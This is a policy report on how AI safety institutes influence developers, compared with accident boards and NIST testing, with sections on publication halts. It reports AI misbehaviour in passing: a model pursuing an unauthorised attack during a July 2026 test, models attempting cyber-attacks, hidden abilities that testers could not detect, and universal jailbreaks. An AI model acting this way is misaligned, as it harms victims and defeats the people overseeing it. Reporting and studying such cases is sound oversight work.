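On 16 October 2026 the US centre, the NSA and CISA issued voluntary practices to help organisations deal with incidents involving AI systems. It is unclear whether any developer has adopted them. Some companies may already have been doing much of what the agencies recommend, and others may adopt the practices without announcing it.

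Two earlier incidents provide a rough baseline for judging whether companies handle future ones better. OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack about a week after Hugging Face detected it. Google reported in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, and did so only after the Wall Street Journal inquired, according to KTVU. Disclosure within days and without a journalist's prompting would be an improvement, but it would not show that the guidance was responsible, because investors, customers and Congress are also pressing for it.

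In the weeks after the guidance appeared, Anthropic set up restricted computing systems for its most sensitive models and planned a 14-day wait before using new models to help develop their successors. Amodei presented these precautions as the company's own decisions, and their timing alone does not show that Anthropic adopted them because of the guidance.

The UK institute has been less prescriptive. On 12 October AISI set out which technical practices it thought developers most urgently needed and said it would work with industry and others to develop them, so companies had no finished standard to adopt that autumn. The institute had already published principles for testing safeguards in February 2025, and that September it explored with the National Cyber Security Centre how companies could handle reports of safeguard flaws. It is not publicly known how far developers follow either.

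OpenAI supports common standards in principle. Its *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what an outside evaluation should disclose, including the system tested, the tools it could use and the checks on the results. This list overlaps with the guidance that the international network of institutes gives evaluators. OpenAI may have learned from the institutes, they may have learned from OpenAI, or both may have reached the same conclusions after testing models for long enough.

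It would be easier to tell whether developers had adopted a piece of guidance if they named it and said what they changed because of it. The institutes could also ask them for this information. Some transport safety bodies publish each recommendation with the recipient's reply, but neither AI institute appears to keep a public list like this.

### The problem of attributing change

Even the well-documented repairs are difficult to use as a measure of influence, because developers choose which findings to disclose and have more reason to describe a flaw they fixed than one they left alone. Ten published repairs could come from ten findings or a hundred. An outsider would need the total number of findings, including those the company rejected, to calculate the share that led to repairs.

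When advice is confidential, the public record understates an institute's influence. If a company dropped a risky feature after feedback of the kind NIST planned in 2024, the public would probably never learn that the feature had existed, and the institute would get no credit for what might be its most useful work.

Some repairs would also have happened without the institutes. OpenAI's biological safeguards went through more than 5,000 hours of other testing in the same period, and Anthropic pays members of the public who report flaws. If another tester would have found the same weakness a month later, the institute contributed a month of extra protection. That is more valuable for a product already in public use, as ChatGPT Agent was, than for an unreleased prototype.

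Developers could fairly easily measure how many of an institute's findings are new to them. Suppose an institute reports 12 flaws to a company whose own testers had already recorded 9 of them. The institute has then added 3 new findings and confirmed 9 old ones. The company could publish those two numbers without revealing anything useful to an attacker. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic included such a comparison in its 2025 account.

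Trends across the industry are even harder to attribute. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that when the UK institute found in December 2025 that safeguards were taking longer to defeat, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, emphasised its work with developers to find and fix flaws. The improvement coincided with that work, but companies were also spending their own money on safeguards and had a steady supply of public jailbreaks to learn from.

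Companies that volunteer for testing probably take safeguards more seriously to begin with, so comparing them with companies that do not volunteer would give a misleading measure of the tests' effect. Comparing models from the same company avoids part of that problem. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without the British tests that its earlier models had undergone. If attackers found more serious flaws in its safeguards than in those of comparable Anthropic models, that would be modest evidence that the tests had been preventing such flaws. The evidence would be only modest because American officials may have tested the model instead, and because Anthropic restricted it to approved organisations, which gave attackers fewer chances to find flaws.

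## What older advisory bodies show

The United States has older public bodies that assess companies' products or recommend changes but cannot require them. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents, and the Chemical Safety Board (CSB) investigates chemical accidents. NIST, which houses the US AI centre, also tests face recognition software that companies submit voluntarily. All three have operated for more than 25 years, long enough to show which arrangements make advice hard to ignore.

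### The National Transportation Safety Board

NTSB's *Responding to our Safety Recommendations* states that the board "can only make recommendations and advocate for their prompt enactment". But its investigators have legal powers to enter an accident site, test wreckage, inspect company records and issue subpoenas that a court will enforce. An airline can reject the board's advice but must hand over the flight recorder. The NTSB lacks only the power to enforce its advice, while the AI institutes also lack the power to compel evidence.

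A right to evidence does not help investigators if no one kept a record. In January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 over Oregon. According to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, four bolts were missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft, and workers had opened the panel during manufacture without the required paperwork. An AI institute with subpoena powers would have the same problem if a developer had not logged what its AI agents did.

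The NTSB does much of its technical work in its own laboratories. In 2025 it completed 210 reports on materials and finished work on 529 recorders and other devices. Few laboratories in the world can recover data from a badly damaged recorder, and 38 of the 478 devices that arrived that year were foreign. The board is far bigger than either AI institute. Its *Fiscal Year 2026 Budget Request* (2025) asked for $145 million and the equivalent of 445 full-time staff.

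The board relies on the party system for knowledge of a particular aircraft or ship. It invites organisations whose products, staff or operations were involved in the accident to send technical experts, but not lawyers or insurers. These parties help collect the facts and can propose findings, but the board alone decides the probable cause. A manufacturer has good reason to take part because it learns early what went wrong with its product.

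A company that takes part in an NTSB investigation can lose the benefits of doing so. In June 2024 Boeing gave reporters details of the Alaska Airlines investigation without permission. The NTSB let the company remain a party but cut off its access to investigative information and barred it from questioning witnesses at the hearing.

The party system's weakness is that the companies with the most useful knowledge may also face the largest lawsuits. RAND's *Safety in the Skies* (2000) warned about this conflict of interest and urged the board to use independent experts more. AI institutes have a similar problem when they need a developer's help to understand its model, and they have fewer experts of their own to check what the developer tells them.

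Congress placed the National Transportation Safety Board within the Department of Transportation in 1967. It made the board fully separate in 1974 because the board might have to criticise the department in an investigation. The president nominates the five members, and the Senate confirms them for five-year terms. These fixed terms give members only limited protection from dismissal. President Trump dismissed the vice-chairman, Alvin Brown, in May 2025.

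### Replies, tracking and the 82 per cent

The Secretary of Transportation must reply in writing to NTSB recommendations within 90 days. The reply must include a timetable for anything the department will adopt and reasons for anything it refuses, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the law, *Secretary of Transportation’s Responses to Safety Recommendations*. The Secretary must also report to Congress. If that report does not arrive, the board notifies the House and Senate committees responsible for transport, according to FindLaw's *Secretary of Transportation's responses to safety recommendations*.

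Boeing, airlines and state governments have no such duty to reply, although the board asks every recipient to answer within 90 days, or 30 if the matter is urgent. It puts pressure on them through CAROL, a public database that lists each recommendation and its status, so anyone can see when a recipient has not replied.

The board keeps a recommendation open until it is satisfied or gives up, which usually takes several years. NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* describes one that followed the September 2022 crash of a seaplane in Washington state, which killed all ten people on board. A lock ring was missing from part of the tail. The manufacturer, De Havilland Canada, rewrote its maintenance manual so that mechanics must fit a new ring whenever they disassemble that part. The board closed this recommendation and two related ones in April 2026.

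By the end of 2025 the NTSB had closed more than 13,000 recommendations, 82 per cent of them acceptably. The board counts a recommendation as acceptably closed if the recipient did what it asked, did more, or did something else that the board considered good enough.

The cumulative acceptance rate has barely moved in decades. It stayed between 80.5 and 82.5 per cent from 1988 to 2008, according to NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009). It is stable mostly because each year adds little to the running total. The NTSB closed 125 recommendations in 2025, and if recipients had rejected all of them, the cumulative rate would have fallen by less than one percentage point. Of the 125, 113 were closed as acceptable and 12 as unacceptable, a rate of 90 per cent. The board's website gives 67 and 9 for the same year without explaining the difference, but the share is similar.

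Some recipients resist recommendations much more than others. Of the 15 recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates air safety, that were closed in 2025, 6 ended unacceptably, compared with 6 of 110 for all other recipients. InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* found that nearly a quarter of the recommendations to the FAA over 25 years had ended unacceptably or been replaced by a new recommendation after another crash. The rail regulator's record looks worse, as it had acted on only 5 of 81 recommendations, according to a journalism centre's analysis reported in *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026).

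At the end of 2025, another 197 recommendations to federal transport agencies and the Coast Guard were open with responses the board considered unacceptable. Counting all of these as refusals would lower the overall rate only to about 81 per cent. But the rate gives a new page in a manual the same weight as a national rule that would cost an industry billions, and recipients probably accept cheap recommendations more readily.

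Even a disaster does not guarantee quick action on every recommendation. After an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, the Secretary of Transportation acted immediately on the National Transportation Safety Board's urgent recommendations. The board's final report, a year later, contained 50 more. Six months after that, Homendy (2026) complained in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations* that serious gaps remained.

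Organisations make many changes without a formal recommendation. The NTSB recorded 356 such "safety actions" in 2025. For example, after investigators talked to Boston's transit authority about a streetcar derailment, the authority began fitting cameras to all its streetcars. These actions resemble the repairs AI developers make after a private report. They are just as hard to attribute, because the board's definition includes changes an organisation made independently of an investigation.

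### The Chemical Safety Board

Congress created the CSB in 1990 on the model of the NTSB, and the board began work in 1998. Like the NTSB, it can enter sites and issue subpoenas but cannot enforce its recommendations. It has a budget of about $14 million and fewer than 50 employees, according to WTOP News' *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia’s chemical disasters* (2026). Both figures are roughly a tenth of the NTSB's.

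The U.S. Chemical Safety Board looks for the causes of chemical accidents, including causes that no rule covers, while regulators mainly look for broken rules. After a toxic release killed a worker at a DuPont plant in West Virginia in 2010, the board blamed poor planning, poor communication and postponed maintenance. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Threatens Key OSHA Ally With Plan for Chemical Safety Cuts* notes that the law requires board members to have expertise in fields such as accident reconstruction and safety engineering.

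The board has repeatedly struggled to fill those seats. For part of 2020 it had only one of its five members, according to Safety+Health's *EPA OIG report examines short-staffed Chemical Safety Board's management challenges*. In 2022 the chair resigned, and a federal watchdog found vacancies in essential posts, disputes among leaders and a backlog of investigations, Insurance Journal reported. By November 2025 the board was down to two members. Both terms expire in February 2027, according to Safety+Health's *Inspector general says vacant seats may hinder Chemical Safety Board's effectiveness*. If nobody replaces them, no one will be left to vote on the status of recommendations.

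Staffing below board level has improved somewhat. The EPA Office of Inspector General listed staff vacancies and attrition among the CSB's main challenges for 2025. Its 2026 report, *The CSB’s Fiscal Year 2026 Top Management Challenges*, kept only the empty board seats and information security.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Labor Department must reply to CSB recommendations in writing within 180 days, but they face no penalty if they don't. The Labor Department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplaces, missed the deadline in 2003 on a proposal to regulate reactive chemicals, and EHS Today's *OSHA Misses Reactive Chemical Deadline* (2003) predicted that it would face no consequences. An agency can also send a reply that effectively refuses a recommendation. The CSB later judged OSHA's responses to recommendations from 2002 and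 2007 unacceptable. The 2007 recommendation followed an explosion at a BP refinery that killed 15 workers.

By August 2026 the CSB had closed 927 of its 1,054 recommendations, or 88 per cent, according to the counter on CSB's *RSS Feeds*. This does not show a better record than the NTSB's 82 per cent, because the counter combines successes with recommendations closed for other reasons. The CSB also closes a recommendation when the recipient refuses and further persuasion seems pointless, when the plant no longer exists, or when the board changes its mind.

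| Date | Recommendations made | Closed | Open | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | 788 | 599 | 189 | 76% |
| December 2020 | 841 | 708 | 133 | 84% |
| August 2026 | 1,054 | 927 | 127 | 88% |

The share of recommendations closed can also rise because a board makes fewer new ones. Between the first two dates, the CSB made 53 new recommendations, about 14 a year, while it worked through old ones. It then made 213 in less than six years.

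Didion Milling carried out all nine CSB recommendations that followed a 2017 dust explosion at its Wisconsin plant, according to Chemical Processing's *CSB Flags Decommissioning Hazards After Fatal West Virginia H₂S Release*. Yenkin-Majestic, whose Ohio resin plant exploded in 2021 and killed a worker, never gave a substantive reply to five CSB recommendations. Processing Magazine's *CSB renews call for safety action after fatal Ohio resin plant explosion* reports that the company pleaded guilty to federal criminal charges on 1 September 2026 and ignored another letter from the CSB nine days later. Unlike the prosecutors, the CSB had no power to compel the company and could only publicize its failure to respond.

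President Trump has tried to abolish the board in six budget requests since 2017. OPB (2026) reported that the White House argues the board duplicates the work of the EPA and OSHA, and that the administration has also called it unconstitutional. The board's own *Budget Request FY 2027* contains the latest attempt, a proposed budget of $0. Congress has refused every earlier request.

A House subcommittee wanted to cut the 2027 budget of the Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) to $8.2 million. On 26 May 2026, a tank ruptured at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, and killed 11 people. Eight days later the full House committee approved $14 million, according to KIRO 7's *Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board at risk of losing funding* (2026), though the money still needed approval from both chambers and the president. The CSB was still operating in October.

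The American Chemistry Council, which represents chemical companies, has lobbied to keep the US Chemical Safety Board because its members find the board's reports useful. An advisory body evidently benefits when the industry it criticises supports it, and OpenAI's calls for a better-funded US centre suggest that AI institutes could gain similar support. It is less clear that a company would keep supporting an institute after a report that threatened its main product.

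### NIST's face recognition tests

NIST has run public tests of face recognition since the 1990s and has accepted new software continuously since 2017. It cannot require anyone to submit software. Developers anywhere in the world can choose to submit a compiled program, which NIST runs on its own computers but cannot easily read.

NIST tests face recognition software on photographs from government collections, such as police mugshots and visa applications, which it does not release. Developers cannot train their software on these photographs or buy a comparable set. NIST measures how often the software mistakes two people for one (a false positive) and how often it fails to recognise the same person in two photographs (a false negative). It publishes the error rates under the developer's name.

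The developer can return with an improved version, and everyone can see whether it has moved up the table. In 2014 the best software failed in about 4 per cent of searches for a person in a large database. By 2018 the rate was 0.2 per cent. A new generation of neural networks probably accounts for most of the improvement, but buyers could see from the repeated tests how quickly older products had fallen behind.

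In December 2019 NIST used the same arrangement to examine a less welcome question, how accuracy varied with sex, age and race or country of birth. *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) tested 189 programs from 99 developers on more than 18 million photographs of about 8.5 million people. When the software compared one photograph with another, false positives were often 10 to 100 times as common for some groups as for others. A program that wrongly matched 1 in 10,000 pairs of white faces might wrongly match 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 pairs of Asian or African American faces.

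The differences varied by program. Some programs from Asian developers had no such gap between Asian and white faces, which suggested training data as a possible cause. Some of the most accurate programs had very small gaps. Buyers could therefore use the results to choose a better product, and developers could not claim that the whole technology had the same flaw.

Vendors take part in NIST's tests mainly to attract buyers. A police force or border agency can seldom test dozens of products itself, so a good NIST result is valuable advertising. Some governments have gone further. A 2022 Virginia law, for example, lets police use only face recognition software that NIST has evaluated and found to have at least 98 per cent true positives, with little variation between demographic groups. The test is still voluntary, but a company that skips it cannot sell this software to Virginia police.

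A company with other customers can decline NIST's tests. Amazon sold face recognition to police but did not submit its product for the 2019 study, saying that NIST's test did not suit a cloud service. Companies can also submit a prototype that differs from what they sell, in which case NIST would publish accurate results for software that no police force uses.

### Which features the AI institutes have

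| Feature | NTSB | CSB | NIST face recognition tests | UK AI institute | US AI centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right to evidence | Yes, with subpoenas | Yes, with subpoenas | No | No | No |
| Duty to reply | Secretary of Transportation, 90 days | EPA and Labor Department, 180 days | None | None | None |
| Public tracking | Status of every recommendation | Status of every recommendation | Named results, updated each round | None found | None found |
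| Statutory independence | Separate agency since 1974 | Separate agency, often short of members | No, part of NIST | No, part of a ministry | No, part of NIST |
| Buyers who rely on results | Not its main route | Not its main route | Yes, including governments | Little public evidence | Little public evidence |

NIST's face recognition tests have no more legal power or independence than the AI institutes, yet they attract developers from around the world. They are the most encouraging precedent for the US centre, which is also part of NIST. The agency's newer AI tests already use sealed data.

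NIST's way of testing face recognition programs is harder to apply to frontier models. Developers can send NIST their face recognition programs because the programs are small, but the weights of a frontier model are among a company's most valuable secrets. The correct answer to a face comparison is also known in advance and does not go out of date, whereas some of the UK institute's hacking challenges became too easy within about a year.

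Buyers' interests differ as well. A police force wants accurate face recognition, so a high score helps the vendor win sales, but a high score for helping to make a biological weapon does not help an AI developer sell its model. Scores for safeguards would be a better basis for competition, because a bank or a ministry wants a model that resists hijacking. If a government required such a score before buying a model, the institutes would gain leverage without any new power over releases.

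### Accidents and predictions

The comparison with the two accident boards has a more basic weakness. The NTSB investigates accidents that have already happened. People can argue about why the panel came off the Alaska Airlines jet, but not about whether it did. An AI institute usually reports on harm that might happen, so the developer can reply, perhaps correctly, that the test was unrealistic.

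Accidents also make the public want answers. The Longview disaster may have helped to save the CSB's budget, although Congress had protected the board before. A warning that prevents a disaster leaves no victims to testify and no proof that the danger was real. The accident boards have part of this problem too, since nobody can identify the crash that a new maintenance manual prevented, but they can at least cite the crash that led to the manual.

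The contrast is not complete, because accident investigators could also examine warnings before anyone dies. Close encounters between helicopters and airliners are such warnings, and NTSB staff searched earlier flight data for them after the collision near Washington. AI also now has incidents of its own, including the attack on Hugging Face and the unauthorised actions during the UK institute's tests in July 2026. An accident board would be a good model for investigating those, while the face recognition tests are closer to what an institute does before a release.

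AI and aviation also move at different speeds. An NTSB investigation can take a year or more, and carrying out its recommendations can take several more years. Late repairs are still worth making because aircraft fly for decades, but an AI developer might replace its model twice before such a process finished. Recommendations this slow would be useful mainly for practices that outlast a model, such as how a company contains its agents or keeps its logs.

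The accident boards also have regulators to persuade. About 80 per cent of the NTSB's aviation recommendations since 2000 went to the FAA. If the FAA agrees with a recommendation, it can make it legally binding, for example by ordering every airline to make a repair. Neither the UK institute nor the US centre has a regulator that can enforce its recommendations in this way, so copying the 90-day rule exactly would oblige a minister to answer for companies they cannot direct.

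A duty to reply would therefore make more sense if it applied to developers themselves. They would have to answer each finding in writing, either accepting it with a timetable or rejecting it with reasons. The institute would list each finding's status without describing any flaw that attackers could still use. A binding duty would need legislation. Until then, an institute could ask for the same commitment in its access agreements, and a developer already fixing most of the testers' findings would have little to lose by agreeing.

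## Publishing findings, and who can stop publication

When the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, it said the model's coding ability was roughly between that of two leading Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reported that in the US centre's own software test, GLM-5.2 was significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. The centre could not order Z.ai to correct its claim, but anyone choosing a coding model could now compare that claim with the centre's result.

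### How a finding can replace an order

Customers who read a bad result can buy something else. The Associated Press compares this to American car safety, where a federal agency crash-tests cars with dummies and publishes the data. That agency also sets national standards, whereas an AI institute can rely only on publicity.

Investors have similar reasons to read test results. Z.ai listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and was planning a second listing in Shanghai. By mid-July it was worth about $65 billion. Prospective investors would want to know if it had overstated what its main product could do, although it is unclear whether the centre's report affected the share price.

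Legislators provide the best-documented example. On 23 July 2026 the two institutes reported that the safeguards of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, had not stopped it from attempting cyber-attacks. Three weeks later Khanna quoted that finding in his letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and asked how the department would prevent similar incidents. He could not have asked so precise a question if the institutes had not published the result.

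Most of these effects depend on naming the model. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* said that protection against misuse "still varies across companies". That may be enough for a minister, but a bank choosing a model needs to know which companies have stronger protection.

### From draft to publication

Neither institute appears to have published a full account of how it decides whether to release a report. The testers write the draft and check the results. Someone must then review the draft for classified information, the developer's trade secrets and details that would help an attacker. In the United States, an official who discloses a company's trade secrets without authority can be prosecuted. The developer may also see the draft, depending on confidentiality terms that are mostly not public.

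Both institutes are part of government departments, so the ministers in charge can overrule a director who wants to publish. Under President Trump's order of June 2026, the director of the NSA also decides when it is appropriate to share assessments of advanced models' hacking abilities with developers and researchers, according to Budd (2026).

The GLM-5.2 report shows how fast the process can be. Z.ai released the model on 16 June, and the centre completed its assessment on 8 July and published it on 17 July (CAISI, 2026). The report is dated 8 July but includes Z.ai's market value on 17 July, so someone edited it on the day of publication. The institutes were even faster with the preliminary report on Kimi K3, although two governments had to agree on the text.

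### What each institute publishes

| Subject | UK institute | US centre |
|---|---|---|
| American models | Reports on Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in 2026 | Joint reports with the UK institute in 2024; since then mostly comparisons within reports on Chinese models |
| Chinese models | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro; Kimi K3 jointly | DeepSeek models, Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-5.2; Kimi K3 jointly |
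| Trends | Frontier AI Trends Report; estimates of how fast hacking skills grow | Charts of the gap between American and Chinese models |
| Methods | Free software and many research papers | Study of cheating; guidance on testing |

The UK institute published 18 posts between 9 June and 26 October 2026, according to AISI's list. One, on 23 October, examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unauthorised attack during the institute's security incident in July. Seven weeks before that post, Anthropic had left the institute out of its tests of Mythos 5.1. The institute published the study even though withholding it might have helped it regain the company's favour.

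The US centre published few reports on particular models even before anyone told it to stop, and those were mainly about Chinese models. In November 2025, for example, CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking and judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. The last full public report on an American model to carry the centre's name seems to be the joint report on OpenAI's o1, from December 2024.

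The reports do include American models for comparison. In the GLM-5.2 report, Mythos Preview scored 57.2 per cent on the ExploitBench hacking test, GPT-5.5 40.7, Claude Opus 4.8 38.1 and GLM-5.2 21.4. The reports therefore show something about how dangerous American models are, but only on the tests the centre chose for a Chinese model.

### The American halt of 2026

In May, White House officials told the centre to take down its announcement of new testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI while they finished the June order. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article syndicated in Hindustan Times, reports that a week after Trump signed the order, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while the government carried out the order. The centre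 could continue testing and working with other agencies.

The article relied on unnamed sources. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, praised Cairncross and said the whole administration was working closely together, but she neither confirmed nor denied the instruction in her quoted statement.

Some officials saw the halt as a struggle over who would control testing. They believed Cairncross and his allies wanted more influence, and some were upset because they thought the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing. If they were right, the halt had more to do with who was entitled to speak for the government than with dangerous information in the reports.

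The first objection from Congress came from the president's own party. On 26 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. He accepted that the NSA should have a large role and asked them to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible", but did not demand an explanation. His office's press release four days later, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), was more direct.

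The reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 followed in July. In August Khanna, a Democrat, asked the Commerce Department for its "specific justifications" for blocking the centre's reports and set a deadline of 1 September. No reply seems to be public. His letter objects to the block but also quotes the Kimi K3 report, which the centre had published after the supposed block.

Khanna's narrower complaint fits the evidence better. Khanna cited reporting that the centre had stopped publishing findings on whether Chinese models repeated Communist Party talking points. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration had told the centre to study this and publish the results "as appropriate". The GLM-5.2 report covers general ability, hacking, resistance to hijacking and safeguards, but has no section on censorship or propaganda. The plan's wording permits that omission but does not explain why the centre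 made it.

### What the instruction covered

The text of the instruction is not public. Press accounts describe it as covering the centre's model assessments, with no exception for foreign models, yet NIST published two assessments of Chinese models within about six weeks. Officials may have meant the instruction to cover only American models, or they may have approved the Chinese assessments case by case. Both reports show Chinese models behind American ones, which would have made the reports easy to approve. Even a rule limited to American models cannot have covered every result, because the GLM-5.2 report names three American models and gives their scores.

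The halt also did not cover all of the centre's other output. In October the centre issued its guidance on AI incidents, and Scale AI released DualChem. The Associated Press report of 8 November that the centre had stopped publishing its research probably referred to the centre's own studies and model reports.

The original instruction was supposed to last while the government carried out the June order. Officials finished the order's testing framework at the start of August, which would have been a natural time to lift the halt, but no one has announced that it was lifted. The centre seems to have published no new model assessment since the Kimi K3 report of 23 July, only an update to that report on 12 August. In late November NIST still showed the GLM-5.2 assessment as news on the centre's page, but this is weak evidence that nothing newer had been published, because the page also omits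 the later Kimi K3 report.

The halt therefore probably continued in practice through the autumn, at least for American models. Staff departures and the lack of a permanent director may explain part of the gap in publication, since a small team with an acting head would publish less anyway.

### Reporting to the White House

Two former government officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions. The article does not name the office, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

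The centre still officially belongs to NIST and the Commerce Department, and an informal arrangement leaves less of a record than a formal transfer. If a White House official suggests that a report should wait, and the acting director agrees, nobody has to sign a refusal that Congress or a court could later examine. However, White House officials could already stop the centre's publications in June, months before the new arrangement became public. The request may have made their existing influence regular.

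Supporters of closer ties hope they will bring the centre prominence and perhaps money, and they are right that it needs prominence. In June the centre seems to have tested an Anthropic model days before the government restricted the model's export, but Transformer found that the results had little influence on the decision. The centre's officials might have been harder to ignore if they had seen the president's advisers every week.

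The argument about money is weaker, because Congress decides the centre's funding. The White House can ask for more, but it had already done so for 2027 before the arrangement became known. Members of both parties have objected to the centre's silence. If closer ties to the White House prolong that silence, the centre could lose support in Congress.

The UK institute's experience suggests that an institute can be close to the head of government and still publish. Jade Leung advised the prime minister while she was the institute's chief technology officer, and it published critical findings throughout that time. But no law protects its reports either, so a future prime minister could stop them as easily as American officials stopped the centre's.

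### The arguments for secrecy

The administration has not publicly explained the halt. According to Hindustan Times, Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted model evaluations to give more weight to security. There are reasonable arguments for their position.

Criminals can use a published report to choose a model. The centre announced that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, and that it never refused to help in ten attack-building tasks. But criminals can download the model and discover this themselves. The case against publishing is stronger for an unreleased American model, because a foreign intelligence service could use a report on its abilities to decide which company to steal from. Even Budd, who wants publication, warned of adversaries stealing American technology.

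Publicity could also make developers less candid. A company that expects a damaging headline may withhold the less restricted model versions that testers need. There is some evidence against this from the UK, where OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before release even though the institute had already published results on GPT-5.5. OpenAI also urged officials in June to preserve the US centre's power, so it evidently did not consider the centre a threat.

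Intelligence agencies have to protect their sources. If a test imitates a method that the NSA has seen a hostile state use, publishing the test could reveal what the agency knows. This is a good reason to keep some joint work secret, but it applies less to most of the centre's own work, since its mission is to lead "unclassified evaluations".

### The arguments for openness

Budd's case for publication is largely about competition with China. He argued that open findings help American researchers build better tests, and that the centre's reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models help businesses avoid them. This argument is stronger for publishing results on Chinese models than results on American ones, since those might embarrass the companies he wants to help.

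Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that decisions about AI safety have "immense public consequence" and that the government should explain them publicly. He also believes the administration's focus on national security overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. In the same article, Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists hoped that nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would make policy. Publishing findings would help such experts resist pressure, because officials cannot quietly soften a figure that is already public.

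Publication also lets outsiders find mistakes. The centre's July report gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4 per cent on ExploitBench, with a margin of 0.9. Six days later, the joint report by UK AISI and CAISI gave it 24 per cent on the same test and did not explain the difference. There may be a harmless reason, such as a different setting or a repeated run. Because both reports are public, a researcher who notices the discrepancy can ask about it.

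### Delayed and redacted reports

An institute can delay a report until the developer has had time to fix the problem. The UK institute published its full findings on GPT-6 Astra 25 days after OpenAI published the system card. AISI says its July 2026 study of open-weight models drew on internal tests from 2025, so some results went unpublished for much longer.

Software security researchers often give a company 90 days before they publish a flaw. That may be too long for AI models. If the UK institute had waited 90 days from Astra's system card, its report would have appeared in early December, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. A shorter deadline, extended only for flaws the developer was still repairing, would give customers the information while they were still using the model.

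Redaction protects dangerous details without hiding the result. The centre published GLM-5.2's scores on private tests of hijacking and biological safeguards but withheld the questions. The text of the Kimi K3 report withholds more by describing the leading American models as a group. This avoids singling out individual companies, but a customer cannot tell from a group average which model is safest.

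The centre could also keep a public list of its tests, with the model, the date and the status of any report for each. Entries for unreleased models could wait until release. The public would then know how many of the centre's evaluations had results that remained secret.

Budd's phrase "to the extent possible" does not specify who decides what is possible. If the officials who ordered the halt decide this without a deadline or written reasons, a delay can become permanent without anyone admitting it. The centre could require any official who blocks a report to record the reason and review the decision after a fixed period. Congress could then ask to see those records, in private if necessary.

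## Advising ministers and shaping law

On 15 April 2026 two British ministers wrote to business leaders, warning that AI models could now do work that had required rare expertise, such as finding weaknesses in software (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026, *AI cyber threats*). They cited the UK institute's tests of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to Digital Watch's *AI-driven cyber threats prompt UK warning to businesses*.

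Few test findings lead to government action so directly. The result was specific, ministers could pass it on without money or a new law, and they credited the institute. It is unclear how many companies improved their defences after reading the letter.

In November the institute's directors gave the prime minister a much broader warning, with no such obvious response.

### The letter of 29 November 2026

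De Zoete and Burnikell wrote four pages to Andy Burnham, who had been prime minister since July. They told him that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this trend was accelerating. It might lead to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds a more capable one without human involvement, and that system builds the next. They said it was "highly uncertain" how far the trend would go.

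They also warned that current safety techniques had "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. No reliable evidence showed that these techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. They said they "believe, though remain highly uncertain" that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it.

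Inc. Russia, a business magazine, lists the evidence for the first claim, much of it from two developers. In August, Anthropic's Claude models did most of the work on 26 per cent of Anthropic's research tasks, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The average OpenAI researcher was directing AI agents that did nearly six eight-hour days' worth of work every day, up from about half a day's worth at the start of the year. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the agents' work in September would have cost about twice as much as the researchers' pay, excluding shares.

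These figures measure how much work AI does, not how much it speeds up research. An agent can, for example, spend eight hours on code that its supervisor throws away. Anthropic had also not yet recorded a case of AI developing a new model entirely by itself.

The gap between work and progress could be large. If AI speeds up a share p of a research project by a factor of s, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

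1 ÷ (1 − p + p/s)

Suppose a project spends half its time on programming and the other half waiting for experiments on scarce computers. If AI makes the programming ten times faster, the project finishes only about 1.8 times as fast, and even instant programming would only double its speed. AI might raise that limit by choosing better experiments and so shortening the wait, but a twelvefold rise in agents' work could still produce far less than a twelvefold rise in progress.

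According to Inc. Russia, De Zoete and Burnikell acknowledged that shortages of computing power and training data, and models' difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results, could slow progress. They also noted that many of the figures were the developers' own assessments. An institute that cannot demand a company's records has little choice but to use the figures the company provides.

The institute had better evidence of its own for the claim about safety techniques. By December 2025 it had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, and its researchers had failed to reliably identify which models were hiding their abilities. These findings support the directors' claim that nobody had reliable evidence that future safeguards would work, though they do not prove that those safeguards will fail.

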